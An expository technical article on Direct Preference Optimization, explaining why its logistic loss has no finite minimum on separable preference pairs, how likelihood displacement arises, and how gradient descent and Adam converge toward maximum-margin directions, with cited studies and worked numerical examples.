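# What gradient descent on separable preference pairs does to a language model

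## Preference pairs, the logistic loss and what separable means

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one that a human rater or another model has labelled as better (the chosen response) and one labelled as worse (the rejected response). DPO uses gradient descent to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Gradient descent changes the model's parameters in many small steps that each lower a numerical loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices and then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward.

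DPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, and it spread quickly among developers of open models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, as models that used DPO. He thinks it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

Training can widen the relative gap between two responses by raising the probability of the chosen one, lowering that of the rejected one, or lowering both, with the rejected one falling faster. The last outcome is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) cites eleven papers on the tendency of both probabilities to fall towards zero. Whether the gap ever stops widening depends on the data, and in particular on whether the pairs are separable, meaning that some version of the model could order every pair correctly at once.

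### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the response so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a complete response y is the product of these token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(first token | x) × p(second token | x, first token) × … × p(last token | x, all earlier tokens)

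A product of many numbers below one is tiny. If a response has 200 tokens and each has probability 0.5, the whole response has probability of about 10^−60. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is easier to handle. In this example, the sum is 200 × log 0.5, or about −139. All logarithms here are natural, and their unit is the nat. A fall of 1 nat divides a probability by about 2.72. Each extra token adds a negative term, so long responses usually have log-probabilities in the negative hundreds, which doesn't indicate a fault in the model.

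A large fall in a response's log-probability can also come from small changes to each token's probability. A drop of 10 nats makes a response about 22,000 times less likely, but if the drop is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token's probability falls by only about 5%.

### From rewards to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a numerical score, or reward, r(x, y), and makes the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depend on the difference of their rewards:

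P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. No finite difference gives 100%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

RLHF looks for a model p whose responses earn high reward without moving far from a reference model p_ref, a frozen model that is usually the checkpoint where training begins. Formally it maximises

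(average reward of responses sampled from p) − beta × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p / p_ref) over responses sampled from p. It is zero only when the two models are identical. The positive constant beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving p away from p_ref.

Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they merge into the average of r − beta × log(p / p_ref). Maximising this is the same as minimising the average of

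log [ p(y | x) / ( p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) ) ]

The denominator is the reference model reweighted by reward. It would make the whole expression a KL divergence, except that it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that at the cost of an added constant that does not involve p. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the optimum is

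p_opt(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = beta × log [ p_opt(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ] + beta × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term in Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a difference of log-ratios, where a response's log-ratio is the log of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Multiplied by beta, this difference is the margin:

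m = beta × ( log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response )

The modelled probability that a rater picks the chosen response is then sigmoid(m). DPO fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means minimising −log sigmoid(m), averaged over the pairs. Written out, the loss for one pair is

loss = log( 1 + exp(−m) )

This is the ordinary logistic regression loss. It takes four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the model being trained and under the reference model. When training starts from the reference model, every margin is initially 0, so every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

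The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−beta × sigmoid(−m) × ( gradient of log p(chosen) − gradient of log p(rejected) )

Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor sigmoid(−m), called the gradient weight, is 0.88 for a pair that the model orders wrongly with m = −2, 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. It shrinks quickly as m grows but never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

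Because beta is often small, a modest margin can require large changes in the log-probabilities. At beta = 0.1, a margin of 5 means the two log-ratios differ by 50 nats.

### What the loss leaves free

The loss depends on the two responses only through the difference of their log-ratios. Take a pair with beta = 0.1 and compare two possible results of training:

| | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Margin | Loss |
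|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −100 | −110 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Model A | −95 | −125 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Model B | −130 | −160 | 2 | 0.13 |

The chosen response has become more likely under Model A and about ten trillion times less likely under Model B. The two models still have equal losses and gradient weights, because B differs from A only by a shift of 35 nats in both columns.

The derivation does not rule out Model B, even though it starts with a penalty for leaving the reference model. It concerns an exact optimum for a reward defined on every response, and Z(x) links those responses. Once Z(x) has cancelled, the loss contains no term for an unseen response, meaning one that appears in none of the prompt's training pairs. Probabilities must sum to one, so unseen responses gain whatever probability the chosen and rejected responses lose. The loss for the pair is the same whichever unseen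 responses gain it.

A positive margin means that the chosen response has gained on the rejected one relative to the reference model, not that it is the more likely of the two. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, which treats DPO as a problem of logistic prediction, and add that both responses may lose probability while their ratio improves. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −140 and the rejected one −110. The gap (chosen minus rejected, not scaled by beta) is −30. Training to a margin of 2 at beta = 0.1 raises the gap by 20 nats, to −10, and the rejected response is still about 22,000 times more likely. Such cases are not rare. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) report in *SimPO* that after DPO the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about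 half of the training pairs.

Many methods related to DPO also train on differences. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that pulls the difference of log-ratios towards a fixed, finite target. SimPO (Meng and colleagues) drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, with a target that the chosen response's lead should exceed.

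### Separable pairs

A set of preference pairs is separable when some setting of the model's parameters, or some direction of change in them, gives every pair a positive margin. For example, one prompt might have three responses, A, B and C, and two pairs, with A chosen over B and B chosen over C. Log-ratios of 2, 1 and 0 (in any units) for A, B and C give both pairs a positive margin, and would do the same for a third pair with A chosen over C.

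Adding a pair with the opposite label, B chosen over A, makes the set inseparable, because its margin is exactly minus the margin m of the first pair and the two can't both be positive. Together the two pairs contribute log(1 + exp(−m)) + log(1 + exp(m)) to the loss, which has its minimum at m = 0. If three raters had preferred A and one had preferred B, the minimum would be at m = log 3, about 1.1, where sigmoid(m) equals the 75% share of raters who preferred A. Without such disagreement, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the loss on separable pairs has no minimum at any finite margin.

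Preferences can also contradict each other indirectly. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the three margins sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Wills and colleagues point out that a larger model does not help, because giving each response a single score cannot produce such a cycle.

Separability is a weaker condition than the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry constrains the strength of preferences as well as their direction, because the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. Raters can violate this and still produce labels for which a model can score every preferred response above the rejected one.

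Theoretical work usually needs a sharper definition. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, approximate the margin as a linear function of the parameters near the start of training. Each pair i then has a fixed feature vector Phi_i, equal to beta times the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected one's. If training starts from the reference model, the pairs are linearly separable when one change of parameters d and one positive number gamma satisfy

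Phi_i · d ≥ gamma for every pair i

This version shows why the number of parameters matters. If a model had a single parameter, and raising it increased one pair's margin but decreased another's, the model could not satisfy both labels even though they don't contradict each other. A model with more parameters than pairs can normally satisfy every label, because the equations Phi_i · d = 1 always have a solution when the feature vectors are linearly independent. This argument fails when the same pair appears twice with opposite labels, because the two feature vectors are then exact opposites.

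Real preference data come close to the favourable case. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that datasets typically have one label per pair, or a few at most, while models have billions of parameters. With so few labels, disagreement between raters is often hidden. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of raters would prefer. If many raters voted, a margin of about 1.4 would fit their votes. A single vote makes the observed preference either 0% or 100%, and even three votes are unanimous about half the time.

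Zephyr, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, is a real example of this. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained it on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, scored by GPT-4. They built one pair from each prompt, with the best-scored response as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected. With only one pair per prompt, there is almost no chance of contradictory labels, and the model has roughly 100,000 parameters per pair. After one pass through the data, it ordered every training pair correctly.

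This is better evidence of separability than any parameter count, because separability requires only that a suitable setting of the parameters exist, and training found one. It does not show that the pairs are linearly separable. Sasaki and Sato assume linear separability, and they caution that the linear approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model. If the data keep several raters' votes on the same pair, the pairs may well not be separable.

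### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the log-probability of chosen responses when training lowers the preference loss. It occurs for a dataset if the average log-probability of its chosen responses is lower after training than before, and for a single pair if the log-probability of that pair's chosen response is lower.

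The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall because a few of them drop sharply while most rise, and it can rise even when many of them fall. The definition also sets no minimum size, so a drop of 0.1 nats counts as displacement, and so does a drop of 100 nats.

Whether displacement matters depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign when those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The two cases can't be told apart from the preference loss, so someone has to look at the responses. In their simplest experiments, they used DPO to train models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Much of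 the lost probability went to lower-case "yes" and versions with a leading space, which is harmless. When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained most included "Yes", the opposite answer.

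## Why the loss has no finite minimum

The DPO loss for one pair, log(1 + exp(−m)), is positive at every finite margin m. It is 0.31 at m = 1, 0.0067 at m = 5 and 0.000045 at m = 10. Suppose the pairs are linearly separable, so that a single parameter change d adds at least gamma to every margin. All margins are zero at the reference model, so a change of t × d gives every pair a margin of at least t × gamma, as long as the linear approximation holds. The average loss is then at most log(1 + exp(−t × gamma)). Increasing t brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, but no finite t makes it zero.

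If some setting of a neural network's parameters orders every pair correctly, all the margins can be positive, but they can't necessarily all grow without limit. Much of the theory avoids this difficulty by studying a tabular model, which can set the probability of every response separately. The margins of separable pairs can then always keep growing.

### Unanimous preferences imply infinite rewards

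Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worked out the consequence for DPO in October 2023, about five months after the method appeared. Suppose that raters always prefer response A to response B. The formula for the optimal policy (the assignment of probabilities to responses that best trades reward against the KL penalty) gives

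p_opt(B) / p_opt(A) = [ p_ref(B) / p_ref(A) ] × exp( −(r(A) − r(B)) / beta )

If r(A) − r(B) is infinite, the right-hand side is zero for every positive beta. The optimal policy therefore never produces B, no matter how likely B was under the reference model or how large the penalty for diverging from that model.

The KL penalty can't prevent this because it stays finite when the policy drops a response. If the reference model gives B a probability of 0.4, a policy that drops B and rescales the other responses' probabilities has a KL divergence of −log 0.6, or about 0.51 nats. The penalty is still finite after multiplying by beta, so an infinite reward difference outweighs it.

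The penalty also weakens well before preferences become unanimous. The table shows how much the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of A to B, compared with the reference model:

| Raters who prefer A | Reward difference | Factor at beta = 1 | Factor at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 | about 1 million |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99 | about 9 × 10^19 |
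| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this to the log-odds of being preferred, which both RLHF and DPO reward when the Bradley-Terry model holds. On that scale, a rise from 99% to 99.75% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 80%. They doubt that anyone wants training to weight the two rises equally. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the last row of the table is the usual case for DPO.

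In theory, RLHF has the same problem, since its reward model should also learn infinite rewards from unanimous labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which therefore underfits the labels and produces finite rewards that the KL penalty can balance. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. The explanation is plausible, but their paper includes no test of it on language models.

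"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" tests DPO on a small problem with no prompt and only three possible responses. The data ranked the responses completely, with one label for each of the three pairs. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put almost all the probability on the top response at every value of beta tested. IPO, the paper's alternative with a finite target, stayed closer to the reference model when the penalty was stronger.

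### Which policies minimise the loss

When there are only three responses and all of them are in the data, the top-ranked one must end up most probable. A language model can produce vastly more responses than any dataset contains, so a wider range of distributions can minimise the loss. Fisch and colleagues describe these minimisers exactly for a simplified case with no prompts, where no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response.

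Their Proposition 1 shows that at every global minimiser of the DPO loss, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's is infinite for every pair and any positive beta. The ratio is measured relative to the reference model. The result holds because the pairs share no responses, so the model can change each margin without affecting the others, and each pair's loss approaches zero only as its own margin goes to infinity.

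Corollary 1 turns this into a condition on probabilities. Provided the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a policy is a global minimiser exactly when

- the rejected responses have a total probability of zero, and
- every chosen response has a probability above zero.

The second condition is very weak, because any positive probability satisfies it. The chosen responses may have a total probability of one in a billion, with the rest on unseen responses. Fisch and colleagues credit Rafailov and others with a related proof that minimisers can assign probability to responses outside the data, and add that the chosen responses may have almost none.

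These minimisers are limits that training can approach but never reach, because a softmax model computes probabilities from exponentials and so never assigns a probability of exactly zero. The loss can go to zero even if the chosen response's probability also goes to zero, as long as the rejected response's probability goes to zero faster.

The assumption that pairs share no responses also matters. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, the loss approaches zero only if the probability ratios of A to B and of B to C both grow without bound. The probability of B must then approach zero, even though B is the chosen response in one of the pairs.

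A small example shows how much the loss leaves undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The data consist of one pair, with A chosen over B, and beta is 0.1.

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.498 |
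| Policy 2 | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.498 |
| Policy 3 | 0.8 | 10^−20 | 0.2 | 4.58 | 0.010 |
| Policy 4 | 0.0001 | 10^−50 | 0.9999 | 10.59 | 0.00003 |

Policies 1 and 2 both make A 79 times as likely as B, so they have the same margin, 0.1 × log 79, or 0.44, and the same loss. Yet Policy 1 produces A about ten times as often as Policy 2. Policy 3 produces A four times out of five and Policy 4 only once in 10,000 attempts, but Policy 4's loss is about 1/400 of Policy 3's.

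The DPO derivation treats beta times a response's log-ratio as its reward, up to a constant that all responses share. Under Policy 1, A's reward is therefore 0.07 higher than C's, while under Policy 2, C's reward is 0.31 higher than A's. No rater compared C with anything, and the loss would be the same whether C was an excellent answer or gibberish.

This freedom also exists when margins are finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar three-response example for the IPO loss, in which raters compare only two of the responses. IPO fixes a finite ratio between those two and leaves the third free, so infinitely many policies minimise the loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises both methods for limiting how far the ratio of two probabilities moves from the reference model but not how far each probability moves.

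A low loss does guarantee the ordering of pairs. Wills and colleagues measure how often a policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. They use a standard result about logistic loss to show that this accuracy falls short of the best achievable by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. If the excess loss is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 14 percentage points. All four trained policies in the table have perfect accuracy by this measure, including the one that almost never produces A.

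### What beta changes

In the RLHF objective, beta sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Fisch and colleagues argue that in DPO with separable pairs, a large beta can slow training's approach to a degenerate policy but can't prevent it. The margin is beta times a difference of log-ratios, so if the margin has to be infinite, the difference must be infinite too, whether beta is 0.01 or 100.

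However, beta determines how far the log-probability ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one must rise to reach any given loss above zero. A loss of 0.01 needs a margin of about 4.6, which takes a rise of 46 nats at beta = 0.1, 4.6 nats at beta = 1, and 0.46 nats at beta = 10. If two runs stop at the same loss, the one with the larger beta has moved this ratio less.

Beta still matters in practice because real training always stops before the optimisation is finished. When Fisch and colleagues trained models to summarise text for 10,000 steps, with values of beta from 0.01 to 100, the best value depended on how often the longer summary was the preferred one in the training data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also mention early stopping as a way to limit the overfitting.

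### When raters disagree, the optimum can be finite

Wills and colleagues state that if a predictor can assign any margin to any pair, its loss over the whole population of raters is lowest when each margin equals the log-odds of the preference. Those log-odds are infinite only if the raters are unanimous.

A policy has less freedom than that, because its margins come from a single score for each response. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this case for a fixed prompt with a finite list of responses. Each comparison pairs two responses drawn from a sampling distribution that gives every response on the list a positive probability. Their Proposition 27 states that the DPO loss then has exactly one minimiser. There, each response's average win rate against opponents drawn from the sampling distribution is the same in the fitted model as among the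 raters.

The proof shows that the loss is strictly convex, up to a constant added to all scores. Strict convexity rules out two different minimisers, but it doesn't guarantee that a finite one exists. For example, log(1 + exp(−m)) is strictly convex and has no minimum. For a finite minimiser to exist, it is sufficient that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Each pair then has some weight on both orders, so the loss goes to infinity as any margin goes to plus or minus infinity.

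The loss can have a finite minimum even when raters agree on every pair. If all raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the pairs are not separable. With equal numbers of each comparison, the loss is lowest when all three margins are zero.

When the optimum is finite, beta works as its role in RLHF would suggest, and a smaller beta moves the optimum further from the reference model. For example, the reference probabilities of A, B and C might again be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with 75% of raters preferring A to B, 75% preferring A to C, and an even split between B and C. The optimal probability of A is then 0.67 at beta = 1 and 0.99997 at beta = 0.1. Both optima are finite in the sense that no response has zero probability, though the second puts nearly all the probability on A.

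The requirement that every response be sampled is the hardest to meet for language models, because no dataset can cover every response a model could write. If raters compare only A and B, and 75% prefer A, a margin of log 3 minimizes the loss. In the example above, with beta = 0.1, that margin makes A 3^10, or 59,049, times as likely as B. The probability of C can still be anything below 1. Disagreement between raters therefore fixes the margin between A and B but not the total probability of unseen responses.

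Even with full coverage, the DPO optimum can depend on how the data were gathered. In Proposition 28, Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is the same for every sampling distribution only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Otherwise, it changes when some responses appear in more comparisons than others, even with unlimited data.

### Unlimited data and too small a model

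DPO can also go wrong when raters disagree, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and data is plentiful. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, trace the problem to the language model. Each setting of its parameters implies a reward for every response, through the log-ratios. If no setting implies the true rewards, DPO can only approximate them. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it minimizes the KL divergence between true and fitted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

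Their example has three responses with true rewards of 3 (best), 2 (middle) and 1 (worst). The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The trained model has a single parameter, theta, and its probabilities are proportional to

- exp(−theta) for the best response,
- exp(theta) for the middle response, and
- 1 for the worst response.

Raising theta makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, so the model can't raise both above the worst. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst, and raters prefer the middle one 73% of the time. DPO raises theta to match that rate. The middle response then becomes more likely than the best one, and the average reward falls below that of the reference model.

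At beta = 10, if only the comparisons of middle with worst determine theta, it becomes 0.1. The probability of the best response falls from 0.33 to 0.30, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. At beta = 1, the probability falls to 0.09 and the average reward to about 1.85. The imbalance in the data need not be extreme. If the other two kinds of comparison are equally common, theta rises once comparisons of middle with worst outnumber each of them by about 3.65 to 1. With a different mix, DPO lowers theta and the best response becomes more likely. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward of the same one-parameter model.

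Separable data do not cause this failure, since every pair receives votes in both directions and the optimal theta is finite. A larger network can reduce the error, and Wills and colleagues use this fact to distinguish it from the misfit that cyclic preferences cause.

Language models have far more parameters than there are training pairs but, as Gopalan and colleagues point out, far fewer than there are combinations of prompt and response. A large model can fit every label in a typical dataset and still be unable to represent an arbitrary reward for every response it might write.

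Whether this harms real models is harder to establish. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant that adds an adjustable number to the reward of each training response. A penalty steers these numbers towards changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This large gain fits their diagnosis, but the added numbers can also supply part of each margin. The language model itself may therefore need to change less to reach the same loss, and that alone could account for some of the improvement.

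These results describe where the loss is lowest, but not which minimiser gradient descent approaches. In the example with A, B and C, Policy 2 has as low a loss as Policy 1. But if the model is a table with one adjustable score per response, gradient descent from the reference model never gets close to Policy 2. Each step raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged, so the probability of A rises towards 1. Fisch and colleagues show that in a bag-of-words model, where responses share parameters through their tokens, the same loss can drive down the chosen response's probability.

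## How gradient descent moves on separable pairs

Unlike a table of separate scores, a language model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so a training step on one pair also changes the margins of the others. The pace of training is still easiest to see with a single pair, because a short formula then describes the whole process.

### One pair

In the linear approximation, a pair's margin is m = Phi · d, where Phi is the pair's feature vector and d is the change in the parameters. Gradient descent moves d in the direction of Phi, at a speed proportional to the gradient weight sigmoid(−m). If the steps are very small and t is the sum of their sizes, the margin grows at the rate

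dm/dt = |Phi|² × sigmoid(−m) = |Phi|² / (1 + exp(m))

where |Phi| is the Euclidean length of the vector. Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(m) and integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives

m + exp(m) = 1 + |Phi|² t

At first the margin grows steadily. Once exp(m) is much larger than m, the solution is close to m = log(|Phi|² t), and each extra unit of margin multiplies the total training time by about 2.7. The table shows the scaled time |Phi|² t needed to reach each margin and how much the log-probability gap between the two responses has widened by then.

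| Margin | Gradient weight | Scaled time | Rise in gap, beta = 0.1 | Rise in gap, beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 10 nats | 100 nats |
| 2 | 0.12 | 8.4 | 20 nats | 200 nats |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 152 | 50 nats | 500 nats |
| 10 | 0.000045 | about 22,000 | 100 nats | 1,000 nats |

Going from a margin of 5 to a margin of 10 takes about 144 times as long as reaching 5 did.

A smaller beta postpones this slowdown. Phi contains a factor of beta, so |Phi|² is 100 times smaller at beta = 0.01 than at beta = 0.1, and reaching the same margin takes 100 times as many steps of the same size. But in units of time that don't depend on beta, widening the gap by the first 50 nats takes a similar time at both values, about 15,200 units at beta = 0.1 and 11,500 at beta = 0.01. The next 50 nats take another 2.2 million units at beta = 0.1, but only about 15,700 at beta = 0.01.

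### Many pairs

The result for many pairs comes from ordinary logistic regression. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on linearly separable examples, with a small enough fixed step size, the parameters after t steps are

d(t) = w × log t + remainder

from any starting point. In the notation of preference pairs, w is the shortest vector for which w · Phi_i is at least 1 for every pair i. It points in the maximum-margin direction, which is the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a parameter change of a given length. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest.

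The loss falls as 1/t, while the direction of d approaches that of w only as 1/log t. Halving the error in the direction therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If training has run for a thousand steps, halving the error takes a million steps in total, and halving it again takes 10^12.

Gradient descent settles on this direction because nearly all of the gradient eventually comes from the pairs with the smallest margins. Once a margin m is large, the pair's gradient weight is close to exp(−m). A pair with a margin of 5 therefore has about 150 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 10, and the ratio keeps growing as both margins grow. Theorists call the pairs with the smallest margins support vectors, and for preference data they are support pairs. If another pair's margin falls behind, its weight rises and the next steps do more to increase that margin. These corrections lead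 to a direction where the support pairs tie for the smallest margin, and that margin is as large as any direction allows.

An example with two parameters shows why the direction settles so slowly. There are two pairs, with feature vectors (1, 0) and (2, 2). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which raises the second pair's margin twice as fast as the first's, so only the first is a support pair. At the start, both pairs have a weight of 0.5, and the parameters move in the direction (1.5, 1), which is 34 degrees from the maximum-margin direction. The second pair's weight soon becomes negligible, but by then the second parameter has risen most of the way to about 0.7, and it never decreases. The first parameter keeps growing as log t, so the angle shrinks slowly and is still about 6 degrees at t = 1,000 and 3 degrees at t = 1,000,000.

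In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) compared a broad family of losses and found that, with fixed steps, none converges faster than those with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. For the exponential loss, they proved that enlarging the steps, by dividing each one by the size of the gradient, improves the rate from 1/log t to log t / √t.

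### Support pairs in preference data

Sasaki and Sato apply the theorem to DPO. Under the linear approximation, DPO on linearly separable pairs is logistic regression on their feature vectors, and the parameter change at time T is

d(T) = A_1(T) × Phi_1 + … + A_n(T) × Phi_n

where A_i(T) is the gradient weight of pair i added up over training. For a typical dataset, the total for a support pair keeps growing, roughly as log T, while the total for any other pair levels off. In the limit, the direction of the update depends only on the support pairs.

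They also bound the number of support pairs, s. Let gamma be the smallest margin along the maximum-margin direction, for a parameter change of length 1, and let lambda be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products Phi_i · Phi_j. Every support pair has a margin of exactly gamma in that direction, so the sum of the s support vectors has a length of at least s × gamma. The length of such a sum is also at most √(s × lambda). Together these give

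s ≤ lambda / gamma²

The bound is useful only when pairs have something in common. If all the feature vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, lambda would be 1, gamma would be 1/√n and the bound would be n. Every pair would be a support pair.

For 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, the bound was 14 support pairs for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium. The calculation uses the direction in which DPO moved each model. It is valid only if every pair has a positive linearised margin in that direction, so these 100 pairs are linearly separable. This is expected with so few pairs and at least 124 million parameters.

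In larger samples of 1,000 pairs, Sasaki and Sato measured the share of total accumulated weight held by the top 10% of pairs. If all pairs had equal weight, that share would be 10%.

| Model and data | After 1 epoch | Later | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, HH-RLHF | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium, HH-RLHF | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
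| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

The two larger models reached a concentration in three epochs (passes through the training data) that took GPT-2 a thousand epochs. After one epoch, the weights were still almost equal in all four models, so a run that stops there misses the later concentration of weight on the hardest pairs.

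The gradient's concentration on hard pairs fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that the parameters move toward the maximum-margin direction. The logistic loss gives harder pairs more weight in the gradient whatever path the parameters take, so any run on pairs of unequal difficulty should show something similar. If mislabelled pairs are among the hardest to fit, they will account for a growing share of the gradient over a long run.

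Sasaki and Sato's log-probabilities fit the logarithmic law less well. Under that law, each tenfold increase in training time should eventually widen the gap by the same amount. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap rose from 12 nats after the first epoch to 54 after 100 epochs and 129 after 1,000. The last tenfold increase added 75 nats, while the hundredfold increase before it added 42. Slow early growth, an optimiser other than plain gradient descent, or feature vectors that changed during training could each explain part of this. Sasaki and Sato do not state the optimiser, the learning rate or beta, so the cause can't be determined from these numbers.

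Sasaki and Sato's other main finding is that most entries of a DPO feature vector are close to zero. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, the share was more than 90% for a representative vector, compared with 4–20% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the gradient of the chosen response alone. They argue that this happens because the chosen and rejected responses often share many tokens, especially at the beginning, and the gradients of shared tokens cancel when one response's gradient is subtracted from the other's. With so many entries near zero, DPO on one dataset should disturb a model's behaviour on another dataset less than SFT does. In GPT-2, their measure of this interference was 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO.

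### Adam and the learning rate

Soudry and colleagues' theorem is about plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or one of its variants. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. Each step is proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If all the gradients slowly shrink by a factor of 100, the first average and the square root both shrink by that factor, so the steps stay the same size.

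Adam largely removes the slowdown in the single-pair formula because it moves each parameter by about one step size at a time, in the direction that raises the margin, however small the gradient weight has become. The margin then grows in proportion to the summed step sizes instead of their logarithm, so a margin of 10 takes only about twice as long to reach as a margin of 5. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved a version of this for many examples in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*. With suitably decaying step sizes, the loss eventually falls at least exponentially in the summed step sizes.

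The learning-rate schedule therefore matters much more under Adam. Decaying the rate linearly to zero halves the sum of the steps, compared with a constant rate. Late in training, this lowers the final margin by only log 2, or about 0.7, under plain gradient descent, but roughly halves it under Adam.

Adam also changes the direction. Zhang and colleagues show that it maximises the smallest margin relative to the largest change in any single parameter (the max norm), rather than the Euclidean length of the change. In the two-parameter example, the gradient always pushes both parameters upwards. A method that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, as Adam nearly does, raises both parameters equally and stays 45 degrees from the direction that gradient descent approaches. Soudry and colleagues had already seen a similar difference in a small experiment, where Adam had still not reached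 the Euclidean maximum-margin direction after two million epochs.

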